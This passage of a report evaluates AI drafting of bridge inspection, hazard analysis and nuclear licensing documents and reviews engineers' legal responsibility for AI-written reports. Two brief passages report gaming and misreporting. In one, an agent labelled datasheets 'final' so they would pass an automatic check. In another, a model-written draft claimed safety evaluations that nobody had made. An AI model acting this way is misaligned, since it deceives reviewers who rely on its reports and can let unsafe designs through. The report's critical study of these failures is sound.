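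| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.64 | 3.95 | 4.22 | 19% |

Without documents, 56% to 64% of the answers were unacceptable. This is strong evidence against letting inspectors ask a chatbot about a specification it can't read. The models did worst on safety drawings for one Connecticut bridge, where they averaged 1.70 without documents and 4.07 with retrieval. The drawings specify a 3/8-inch safety cable. Without them, Claude gave 5/8 inch as the standard size, which could lead an inspector to reject a cable that meets the specification.

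The average scores are less informative than the last column. Accuracy counts for only half of the score, and the rest covers relevance, clarity and terminology. An answer that is completely wrong but perfect in the other respects gets

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 5 = 3$$

which looks like a mediocre answer rather than a dangerous one. On the other hand, the unacceptable answers include refusals. In one case, the search didn't find the passage with an engineer's name, and Gemini answered that the information wasn't listed. An inspector can deal with that by opening the drawing. The scoring model also seems slightly strict. A licensed engineer rated 75 of the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and gave scores 0.41 points higher on average.

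The advantage of giving the model the full document instead of using retrieval is smaller than it appears in the table. Samsami and Sayed left the longest document, a 247-page testing manual, out of the full-document test because it was too long for practical use. Retrieval scored lowest on this manual, with an average of 3.25. On the 60 questions that allow a fair comparison, the full document scored only 0.11 to 0.17 points higher, and the difference was statistically significant only for Claude. Using the full document also required about 35 times as much input text as retrieval.

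Retrieval may do worse in everyday use. In this test, the software searched only the document that contained the answer, and the answers to 66 of the 70 questions were stated outright. By contrast, retrieval lowered scores in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025), which used 450 questions based on a nuclear plant's application to raise its power output. A model based on GPT-4o scored 58.7 out of 100 without retrieval, and 52.7 or 46.3 with it, depending on the search method. The documents may not have contained every answer, but the search also failed in simpler tests. In one, it failed to find the page, out of about 7,000, that gave the maximum design pressure of the reactor's containment building.

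An inspection finding needs both a correct requirement and an accurate account of what is on the site. For a case study in *Automated Inspection Report Generation Using Multimodal Large Language Models and Set-of-Mark Prompting* (2024), Pu, Yang and colleagues had a small model write a report from a photograph of a building site in Shenzhen. The model misidentified a crane and a dump truck, but the researchers still judged that the report met the required standard. The model is now old, but their judgement is a useful warning that a report can contain everything an inspection report should and still describe the wrong equipment.

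### Finding hazards that nobody listed

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team divides the drawings of a plant into sections called nodes. At each node, the team combines words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure to describe deviations such as "no flow". It then discusses what could cause each deviation, what would happen and what would prevent harm. It is much easier to check that the team covered every combination than to establish that it thought of every cause.

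*ChemE-as-Code* (2026), which presents an open-source platform for AI agents in chemical engineering, includes a HAZOP that an agent wrote for an ammonia plant. It covers 16 nodes, 67 deviations and 72 accident scenarios, and proposes 46 actions. The agent rated 59 of 104 initial risks high or very high. Every entry is labelled as a proposal, and no HAZOP team has met to discuss them, so the study is evidence that an agent can fill in the form but doesn't establish whether it found the hazards. Applying just seven common deviations (no, more and reverse flow, and high and low pressure and temperature) to every node would give 112 deviations instead of 67. Some of them would make no sense at some nodes, but a reviewer needs to see which ones the agent left out and why.

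The same project shows why an agent shouldn't control its own approval labels. A reviewer noticed that its 52 equipment datasheets were labeled "final", although the rules required them to remain drafts until someone had checked them. The label was there so that the datasheets would pass an automatic check.

Trials comparing models with people give some idea of what models miss. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) used ChatGPT for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for commands that could make a system unsafe, whether by being given or by being left out. A single pass found some commands that the human analysts hadn't listed but missed others they had. Repeated rounds found everything on the human list and more. Results were best when experts analysed and organised the output after each round, but this took the most time and skill. Matching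 the human list doesn't prove the analysis is complete, since the humans could have missed something too.

*Beyond Words* (2024) found a similar trade-off in risk analysis. Human experts were more accurate, while the models' analyses were more comprehensive and sometimes added risks missing from the reference answers, which the experts never did. The models also found a larger share of the known risks, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025), Kaya, Bovell and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another method without human help, and both showed weaknesses. All of these models are old. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark based on real industrial hazard analyses, describes earlier research as mostly case studies and accounts of particular systems. The evidence supports using AI to suggest additional hazards,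 but not to decide that a list is complete.

Hazards that arise from a combination of conditions may be especially easy to miss. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on 60 scenarios. The models were at least 97.5% accurate when one sensor exceeded its limit. When several readings were high but each was below its own limit, none gave a precautionary warning. Most of the models were older, and whether such a combination deserves a warning is partly a matter of judgement, but hazard studies are meant to make such judgements.

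One way to estimate how many hazards are missing is to have two groups work separately. If the first finds $n_1$ hazards, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The formula assumes that the second group found the same share of all hazards as of the first group's hazards. Suppose a team lists 40 hazards, an AI model lists 45 real ones, and 30 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60. Together they found 55, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to spot. The estimate is still useful, because if it shows that many hazards are missing, there is a clear reason to continue the study.

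Alternatively, people can do the whole analysis while AI writes it up. In *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models*, the safety consultancy Kenexis promotes a method in which a model turns the transcript of a HAZOP meeting into the written record. Kenexis claims this significantly reduces meeting time, though it is promoting its own method. The division of work is sensible because a reviewer can compare the record with what the team said, but any hazard the team didn't discuss would still be missing.

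### AI-drafted nuclear safety documents

Nuclear safety documents contain calculated values, regulatory requirements and arguments that the design deals with every important hazard. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool based on GPT-4o to draft one chapter of such a document for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the draft.

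The analysts found that the draft described systems from other types of reactor, including emergency core cooling and control with boric acid. It listed the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the test facility can host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. It also left out critical information about the facility and included few numbers. Some of these omissions occurred because the retrieval software couldn't read tables or images, or because the design values didn't exist yet.

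The analysts still considered the chapter an acceptable first draft and estimated that it would save about 50% of the writing time. The trial didn't measure the time saved or an error rate, because nobody timed the work and the analysts' comments were qualitative. Sinha Roy and colleagues describe the 50% saving as demonstrated and validated, which is too strong for an estimate based on one chapter.

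The researchers also gave one section to two newer models. The source document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both gave the correct figure, while the Microsoft tool gave 10,500. GPT-5.2 received full marks for factual correctness although it didn't mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. It scored 3 out of 5 for completeness, a score defined as meeting minimum expectations. Claude described the system in detail and received full marks on all four measures. Newer models may remove many of the problems in the draft, but a score for factual correctness doesn't show whether an essential system is missing.

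Some drafts contained placeholders, such as a note that dimensions were still to be confirmed. Sinha Roy and colleagues treat these placeholders as a decline in quality. In a safety document, a placeholder is much better than a plausible number, as long as software blocks the document's release until someone fills in the missing information.

A larger demonstration produced 208 pages in about a day. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) reports that Everstar's tool Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis into sections of a licence application, which would normally take a team four to six weeks. An expert checked the result for accuracy, missing information and consistency. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the expert found it consistent with a "Revision 0", or first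 version, of a document. The department has not announced an error count or the time spent on review, so comparing one day with six weeks overstates the saving.

Gordian sometimes confused safety limits with normal operating ranges. The equivalent error in a bridge report would be to confuse the greatest load the girders can safely carry with the weight of the trucks that usually cross. Both numbers could appear in the source documents, so finding a number there doesn't confirm that the draft uses it correctly. A department spokesperson blamed the gaps in the output on the incomplete preliminary documents, not the tool. That is a fair defence of Gordian, but comparing a draft with its sources can't reveal a hazard that the sources omit.

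A draft can also report safety work that never happened. Mapes and colleagues had a model write part of a nuclear plant's application for a power increase, using other plants' applications as examples. The draft stated that updated earthquake and accident loads were within allowable limits, but nobody had calculated them. It also gave a coolant temperature of 554.2°F instead of 541.1°F. With retrieval from the plant's own documents added, the new draft still gave the wrong temperature (553.8°F), again claimed evaluations that nobody had made, and cited the wrong edition of the engineering code. A subject-matter expert caught these errors by comparing the text with the approved application, but a new application would have no approved version to compare it with.

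The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the finished applications. The NRC says its guidance for power increases covers about 120 technical areas and 17 specialist branches. This structure is good for finding omissions because a cooling specialist and a structural engineer will look for different things. The commission has also given its staff an AI assistant, and an official says AI is shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). If applicants and reviewers use similar models, both may overlook the same hazard.

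The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI makes mistakes in licensing more likely. The errors in these trials support that concern about unreviewed drafts, but they don't show whether an expert-reviewed AI draft is worse than an expert-reviewed human one, because no trial compared the two. A ban would also prevent uses that seem safer, such as searching an application for contradictory values. There is a much stronger case for requiring a named specialist to open the calculation behind every statement that something is within limits.

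### Adapting the bridge procedure

The main steps of the bridge procedure apply to all three kinds of work, but reviewers need different evidence for each. The table is a proposal based on the results above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Bridge step | Design calculation | Site inspection | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record an answer before seeing the draft | A second engineer calculates the result | The inspector records measurements | The team lists hazards |
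| Search for omissions | Compare members and load cases with the drawings | List the clauses that apply to the work | Use drawings, past accidents and several specialists |
| Confirm high-risk statements | Type the inputs from drawings and field records | Type the requirement from the current edition | Open the calculation behind each safety claim |
| Review independently | Use another program or a hand method | Remeasure a sample of the work | Have another group search for hazards |
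| Use seeded errors | Change a support or a unit | Insert an outdated requirement | Remove a known hazard |

The bridge procedure is easiest to adapt to site inspection, where software can put the relevant clause beside the inspector's measurement and the reviewer can check both in seconds. The agency should concentrate on keeping old editions out of the document collection. It should also focus on questions that require several clauses, because the Connecticut study included only four questions that needed interpretation.

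Repeating a design calculation is more useful than reading the draft carefully. A reviewer could read every line of the continuous-girder calculation and find no mistake in the arithmetic. The time that automatic drafting saves is therefore better spent building a second structural model, at least for members whose failure could bring the bridge down.

Hazard analysis needs the biggest change. On the invented bridge, the team leader can list 15 defects and software can check that the draft includes all of them. A HAZOP team has no such list at the start, and a model's suggestions could anchor the discussion before anyone has thought independently. The team should finish its own list first, then go through the AI's additions one by one. It should record each serious hazard it rejects, with the reason, so that a later reviewer can challenge the decision.

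## Legal and professional responsibility for the report

An engineer who seals a report is responsible for its contents, even if an AI model wrote every sentence. If the report is wrong, a licensing board can discipline the engineer but not the model, and a court may separately order the engineer or the firm to pay damages. Engineering boards in North America have begun to explain what this responsibility requires when AI writes the draft. Critics of human oversight doubt that making one person responsible makes the report safer.

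### Responsible charge

US licensing rules use the term "responsible charge" for the control an engineer must have over work before sealing it. The engineer has to direct the work, know it well and be able to answer for the decisions in it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics case from the National Society of Professional Engineers, quotes the society's definition, which requires the engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them does not meet that definition.

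An engineer would normally be in responsible charge if they planned the inspection of the invented bridge with the team leader, decided where to measure girder 4's web, discussed whether the superstructure deserved a 5, and then checked the AI draft against the field record. If a firm instead emailed the same draft to an engineer who had no part in the inspection and wanted it sealed by five o'clock, that engineer would probably not be in responsible charge, even after reading it carefully and correcting all four false statements.

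Who made the engineering decisions matters more than who typed the text. A drafting system makes the two hard to separate, because calling the rust "minor" or leaving out a bearing is also an engineering decision, and an engineer may accept it without noticing that it is one. If the team leader locks the ratings and a defect list before seeing the draft, they are useful evidence that a person made the main decisions, but the sealing engineer still has to have directed that work.

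Responsible charge doesn't cover every bridge report, because a team leader can qualify without an engineering licence and some states may not require a seal. The federal quality-control duties described earlier still apply to a report without a licensed engineer or a seal, but an engineering board may have no licence to suspend.

### What the licensing bodies require

NCEES, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, writes licensing exams and model laws for US boards but can't discipline engineers itself. Its *Delegates decide licensure issues at the 104th annual meeting* (2025) summarises the position on AI that delegates adopted in New Orleans in August 2025. Under this position, engineers keep ultimate responsibility, must not use AI to work outside their competence, and must check AI output independently before using it. Documentation should cover the methods,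 data sources and assumptions behind a result.

Idaho's licensing board sent the full text of the position to its engineers in January 2026. The covering letter in the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) states that the position is not Idaho law or rule. An Idaho engineer therefore can't lose a licence just for departing from it, though someone could cite it as evidence of what a careful engineer does. The position also doesn't define "independent", so two very different checks, asking a second model and sending someone back with a gauge, could both pass as independent.

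In July 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors issued its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which tie AI use to an existing state rule that nobody may seal work unless they were in responsible charge of it. The engineer must oversee all the data that goes into the model and be able to reproduce the output without AI. The board also wants records of the inputs, processing methods, assessments of the tool and validation steps.

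An engineer can easily reproduce a beam calculation by hand but not a narrative word for word, so the sensible reading for a narrative is that the engineer could reach the same findings from the same field record. On that reading, an engineer who can't tell from the evidence whether girder 2 has a cracked weld can't keep the sentence reporting one. The guidelines also allow only input data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. This is a demanding standard for 60 photographs, since any mislabelled ones would have to be found before uploading.

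The most detailed of these documents is the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), which PEGNL, the engineering regulator of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, approved in May. It requires engineers to test an AI tool on problems with known answers, examine how its output changes when the inputs change, and document the results. Because nobody can fully inspect the inside of a large language model, PEGNL expects more human review of its output, along with checks on the supplier and on any documents the system retrieves. Engineers must keep auditable records of the tool's version, its role in the work and the validation steps.

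PEGNL names automation bias as a risk to manage. It can enforce its expectations because engineers who ignore a guideline can face discipline, and they can't use the software's mistake as a defence. But the guideline requires engineers to verify AI output independently using "traditional methods or professional judgment", which leaves a large gap because an engineer who read the draft in a hurry could claim to have used professional judgment.

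NCEES's 2025 position on AI probably still stands after the August 2026 meeting in Henderson, Nevada. *Action Items and Conference Reports* (NCEES, 2026) lists 96 motions for the meeting. None has AI in its title, and none would amend the AI position. The closest would only have asked another committee to edit a model rule on when engineers must report violations involving errors or omissions that could endanger the public. That rule might apply to someone who knows that a colleague seals drafts without reading them. NCEES's notice after the meeting (2026) announced new officers but no decision on AI, though delegates could have raised a motion on AI from the floor.

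Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, predicts in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that state guidance will likely stay uneven. Cornett thinks investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under suitable oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. Cornett also recommends starting with scheduling, summaries and correspondence before using AI for anything an engineer seals, which would make a sealed bridge report a poor place to start. These are one board member's opinions, not NCEES policy.

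### An ethics case about an AI-written report

NSPE's case is hypothetical, but it resembles the situation of a bridge engineer with a new drafting system. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and prepare plans for changes to the infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A is a weak writer and relied on a supervisor, now retired, to check drafts. So Engineer A gives the client's information to an open-source AI tool, which drafts the report, and prepares the plans with another AI tool that is unfamiliar and new to the market.

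Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases, then seals it and sends it to the client as a draft. Engineer A gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds the report satisfactory, although it reads as if two people wrote it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require. Engineer A has not told the client about using AI.

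The society's Board of Ethical Review reached three conclusions:

| Question | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was the use of AI for the report ethical? | Partly | Engineer A was competent and checked the text, but shared the client's data without permission and left out technical citations |
| Was the use of AI for the plans ethical? | No, as Engineer A used it | Engineer A sealed the plans without keeping responsible charge, although using such a tool is not unethical in itself |
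| Did Engineer A have to disclose the use of AI? | No, unless the contract required it | No universal guideline demands disclosure, though the board favours transparency when AI plays a large role |

The first two answers are hard to reconcile with the definition of responsible charge that the board quotes. Engineer A reviewed both documents after AI had drafted them, yet the board found that the report stayed under Engineer A's direction and control. The best explanation is that Engineer A did more than review the report, having observed the site for more than a year, gathered the source material and refined the prompts. The board compares a model to an engineering intern, whose supervisor sets limits on the solution beforehand and challenges the result. For a bridge report, setting those limits would mean deciding what the draft must cover before generating it.

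The board is also inconsistent on disclosure. It writes in its discussion that AI's contribution warranted disclosure under the society's code, but concludes that Engineer A had no duty to disclose. PEGNL is stricter and requires engineers to tell clients when AI materially influences a document. An agency that wants to know how a consultant wrote its bridge reports should require disclosure in the contract.

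The board also treats entering data into the open-source tool as practically the same as making it public, but whether the data leaves the firm depends on where the tool runs. An open model on the firm's own computer can work without sending data out, while a commercial service could store details of a bridge's weak points on someone else's server.

### Whether the EU's human-oversight duty applies

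Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

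These duties probably don't cover a system that only drafts bridge inspection reports. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components used in managing and operating road traffic. A safety component is, roughly, a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Software that closed a bridge automatically when sensors detected movement would probably qualify. A drafting system, however, produces a document that an engineer reads before anyone acts. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work or improve something a person has already written.

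The opposing argument is that a failure of the software can endanger people, because the bridge stays open if a draft omits a critical finding and the reviewer misses it. This argument is stronger for a system that ranks defects by urgency or sends alerts. The Act doesn't mention bridge inspection reports, and a supplier selling in the EU should get legal advice on its product.

The rules for systems listed in Annex III also now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, and also clarified parts of the Act's scope. European Parliament Research expects the whole Act to be in effect in 2028 (*AI Act*, 2025, updated October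 2026). The Article 14 duty therefore doesn't apply until December 2027, even to a bridge system that counts as high-risk under Annex III.

### Liability and insurance

Professional discipline and civil liability are separate. PEGNL can discipline an engineer for ignoring its guideline, but only a court can decide who pays for the damage. In a negligence claim, the court usually asks whether the engineer took the care that a reasonably competent engineer would have taken in the same circumstances. Courts probably won't decide enough cases to show how this standard applies to AI drafts for some time.

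People in the industry expect the engineer to stay responsible. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a report by the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies (the ACEC Research Institute), draws on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, public agencies, technology and consulting companies, insurance, law and licensing, and every group took this view. The institute chose the participants for their experience and didn't try to measure opinion across the profession, so the interviews are decent evidence of what insurers and lawyers are telling firms, but a weak guide to what courts will decide.

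Records can help either side in a lawsuit. A log can support a claim of reasonable care by showing that the engineer opened the note on girder 4 and typed its thickness, or undermine that claim by showing that nobody opened a photograph of girder 2. Deleting logs to remove damaging evidence would be a bad idea, because North Carolina and PEGNL both expect engineers to have records of their checks.

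Professional liability insurance typically covers negligent work up to a limit, but it can't restore a suspended licence. A firm should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers AI-assisted reports and the supplier's mistakes. The firm should also avoid guaranteeing an error-free report, since policies often exclude promises that go beyond ordinary professional care. PEGNL advises settling liability for AI-influenced work in the contract. Doing so matters most when a software supplier's standard terms exclude nearly all responsibility for its model's output.

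### Does requiring a human make the report safer?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found two problems. People mostly can't do the oversight that the policies require, and the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable. Green would instead require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit this case to public review.

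In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if that person had little control, and the system's reputation survives. Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing situation with little warning.

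A bridge engineer could end up in a similar position. Suppose a firm allows 20 minutes to review the invented bridge's draft. With 120 statements and 60 photographs, that leaves

$$\frac{20 \times 60}{120 + 60} \approx 6.7 \text{ seconds}$$

for each. If the false crack or the missing bearing gets through, the engineer's seal is on the report, while the manager who set the 20 minutes may never appear in the complaint.

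The argument for holding licensed engineers personally responsible is that they don't have to accept those 20 minutes. Someone who can lose a licence has a strong reason to demand enough time, turn down work outside their competence and refuse to seal a bad report. The rules support this. When someone overrules an engineer's professional judgement and endangers the public, engineers in North Carolina must notify the employer or client, other affected parties and regulators of the possible consequences, according to ethics training material from the state's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026). An office worker who oversees an algorithm seldom has such backing.

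The comparison with pilots also supports the defenders. The crew of Flight 447 had minutes to respond, but a routine bridge report can wait days while the engineer phones the team leader or sends someone back to the bridge. An engineer's lack of control over a draft therefore comes mainly from workload, missing evidence and pressure to sign, all of which an agency can change.

But liability is a weaker incentive than it sounds, because serious harm from any one report is so rare. If extra review lowers the chance of a successful claim by $\Delta q$, and such a claim would cost the engineer $L$, the engineer's expected saving is

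$$B = \Delta q \times L$$

Suppose an extra hour lowers that chance by 1 in 10,000 and a claim would cost the engineer \$500,000 in lost income and uninsured damages. The hour is worth \$50 to the engineer, less than the \$120 it costs. These numbers are invented, and most engineers care about safety for reasons other than lawsuits. But an engineer who owns a small firm and works for a fixed fee could face the full risk of liability and still have a financial reason to hurry.

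An employee's power to refuse to seal a report is also limited, because the employee may lose the job and the firm can look for someone more willing. Engineers who work for public agencies may have legal protection from personal damages, which further weakens the incentive to review carefully. The catch rates discussed earlier don't show whether personal liability improves review, because no study compared reviewers who were personally liable with reviewers who weren't.

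### What the rules demand

If responsibility secures a proper review, as the defenders claim, the rules should cover how long a review takes, what evidence the reviewer must see and how well the review works. The table shows what each rule requires.

| Source | Time for review | Evidence | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES position of 2025 | Nothing | Documented methods, data sources and assumptions | Independent checks, with no target |
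| North Carolina guidelines | Nothing, though oversight must continue throughout the work | Verified inputs, and records of inputs, outputs and validation | Regular validation, with no target |
| PEGNL guideline | Nothing | Tool version, sources and validation steps | Tests of the tool on known answers, with no pass mark and no test of the reviewer |
| NSPE case | Nothing, though a cursory review was inadequate | Cross-checks and technical citations | Nothing |
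| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems only | "Necessary support" for overseers, with no minimum | Technical documentation and logs | The supplier must state the system's accuracy, but nobody has to measure the overseer's |

The critics have the stronger argument on time and measured performance. An engineer could follow every North American document in the table and still catch only a third of the errors in a draft, and neither the engineer nor the board would know. PEGNL comes closest to asking for proof, but the proof would be about the tool. Testing the tool doesn't answer Green's objection that nobody has shown human review works.

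The defenders have a stronger case on evidence of review. Verified inputs, documented sources and records of checks make it harder to pass off a quick read as a review, and they let an investigator see whether the engineer had real control. Competence requirements are also a safeguard, because they bar a firm from giving the draft to whoever is free. The rules therefore do more to help establish afterwards whether the engineer behaved properly than to ensure that the review catches errors.

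Removing the engineer's responsibility would make this worse, because the supplier and the agency would have even less reason to listen when an engineer objects. It makes more sense to also hold responsible the people who control the conditions of the review. PEGNL already requires firms to have internal policies on approved tools and workflows. A licensing board could extend this by requiring each firm to name the manager who approved the drafting system, set a review time based on its own trials, and report what share of deliberately inserted errors its reviewers catch. If a report then proved wrong, investigators could question the manager about the 20-minute review time, in addition to questioning the engineer about the crack.

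No board in the table requires this yet, so an engineer has to negotiate it. Before agreeing to seal AI-drafted reports, the engineer can ask for a role in planning the inspections, access to the full field record, enough time for each review, and a written right to reject a draft without penalty. If the firm refuses, the engineer should decline to seal the reports, because they would be nominally in responsible charge without the control it requires.
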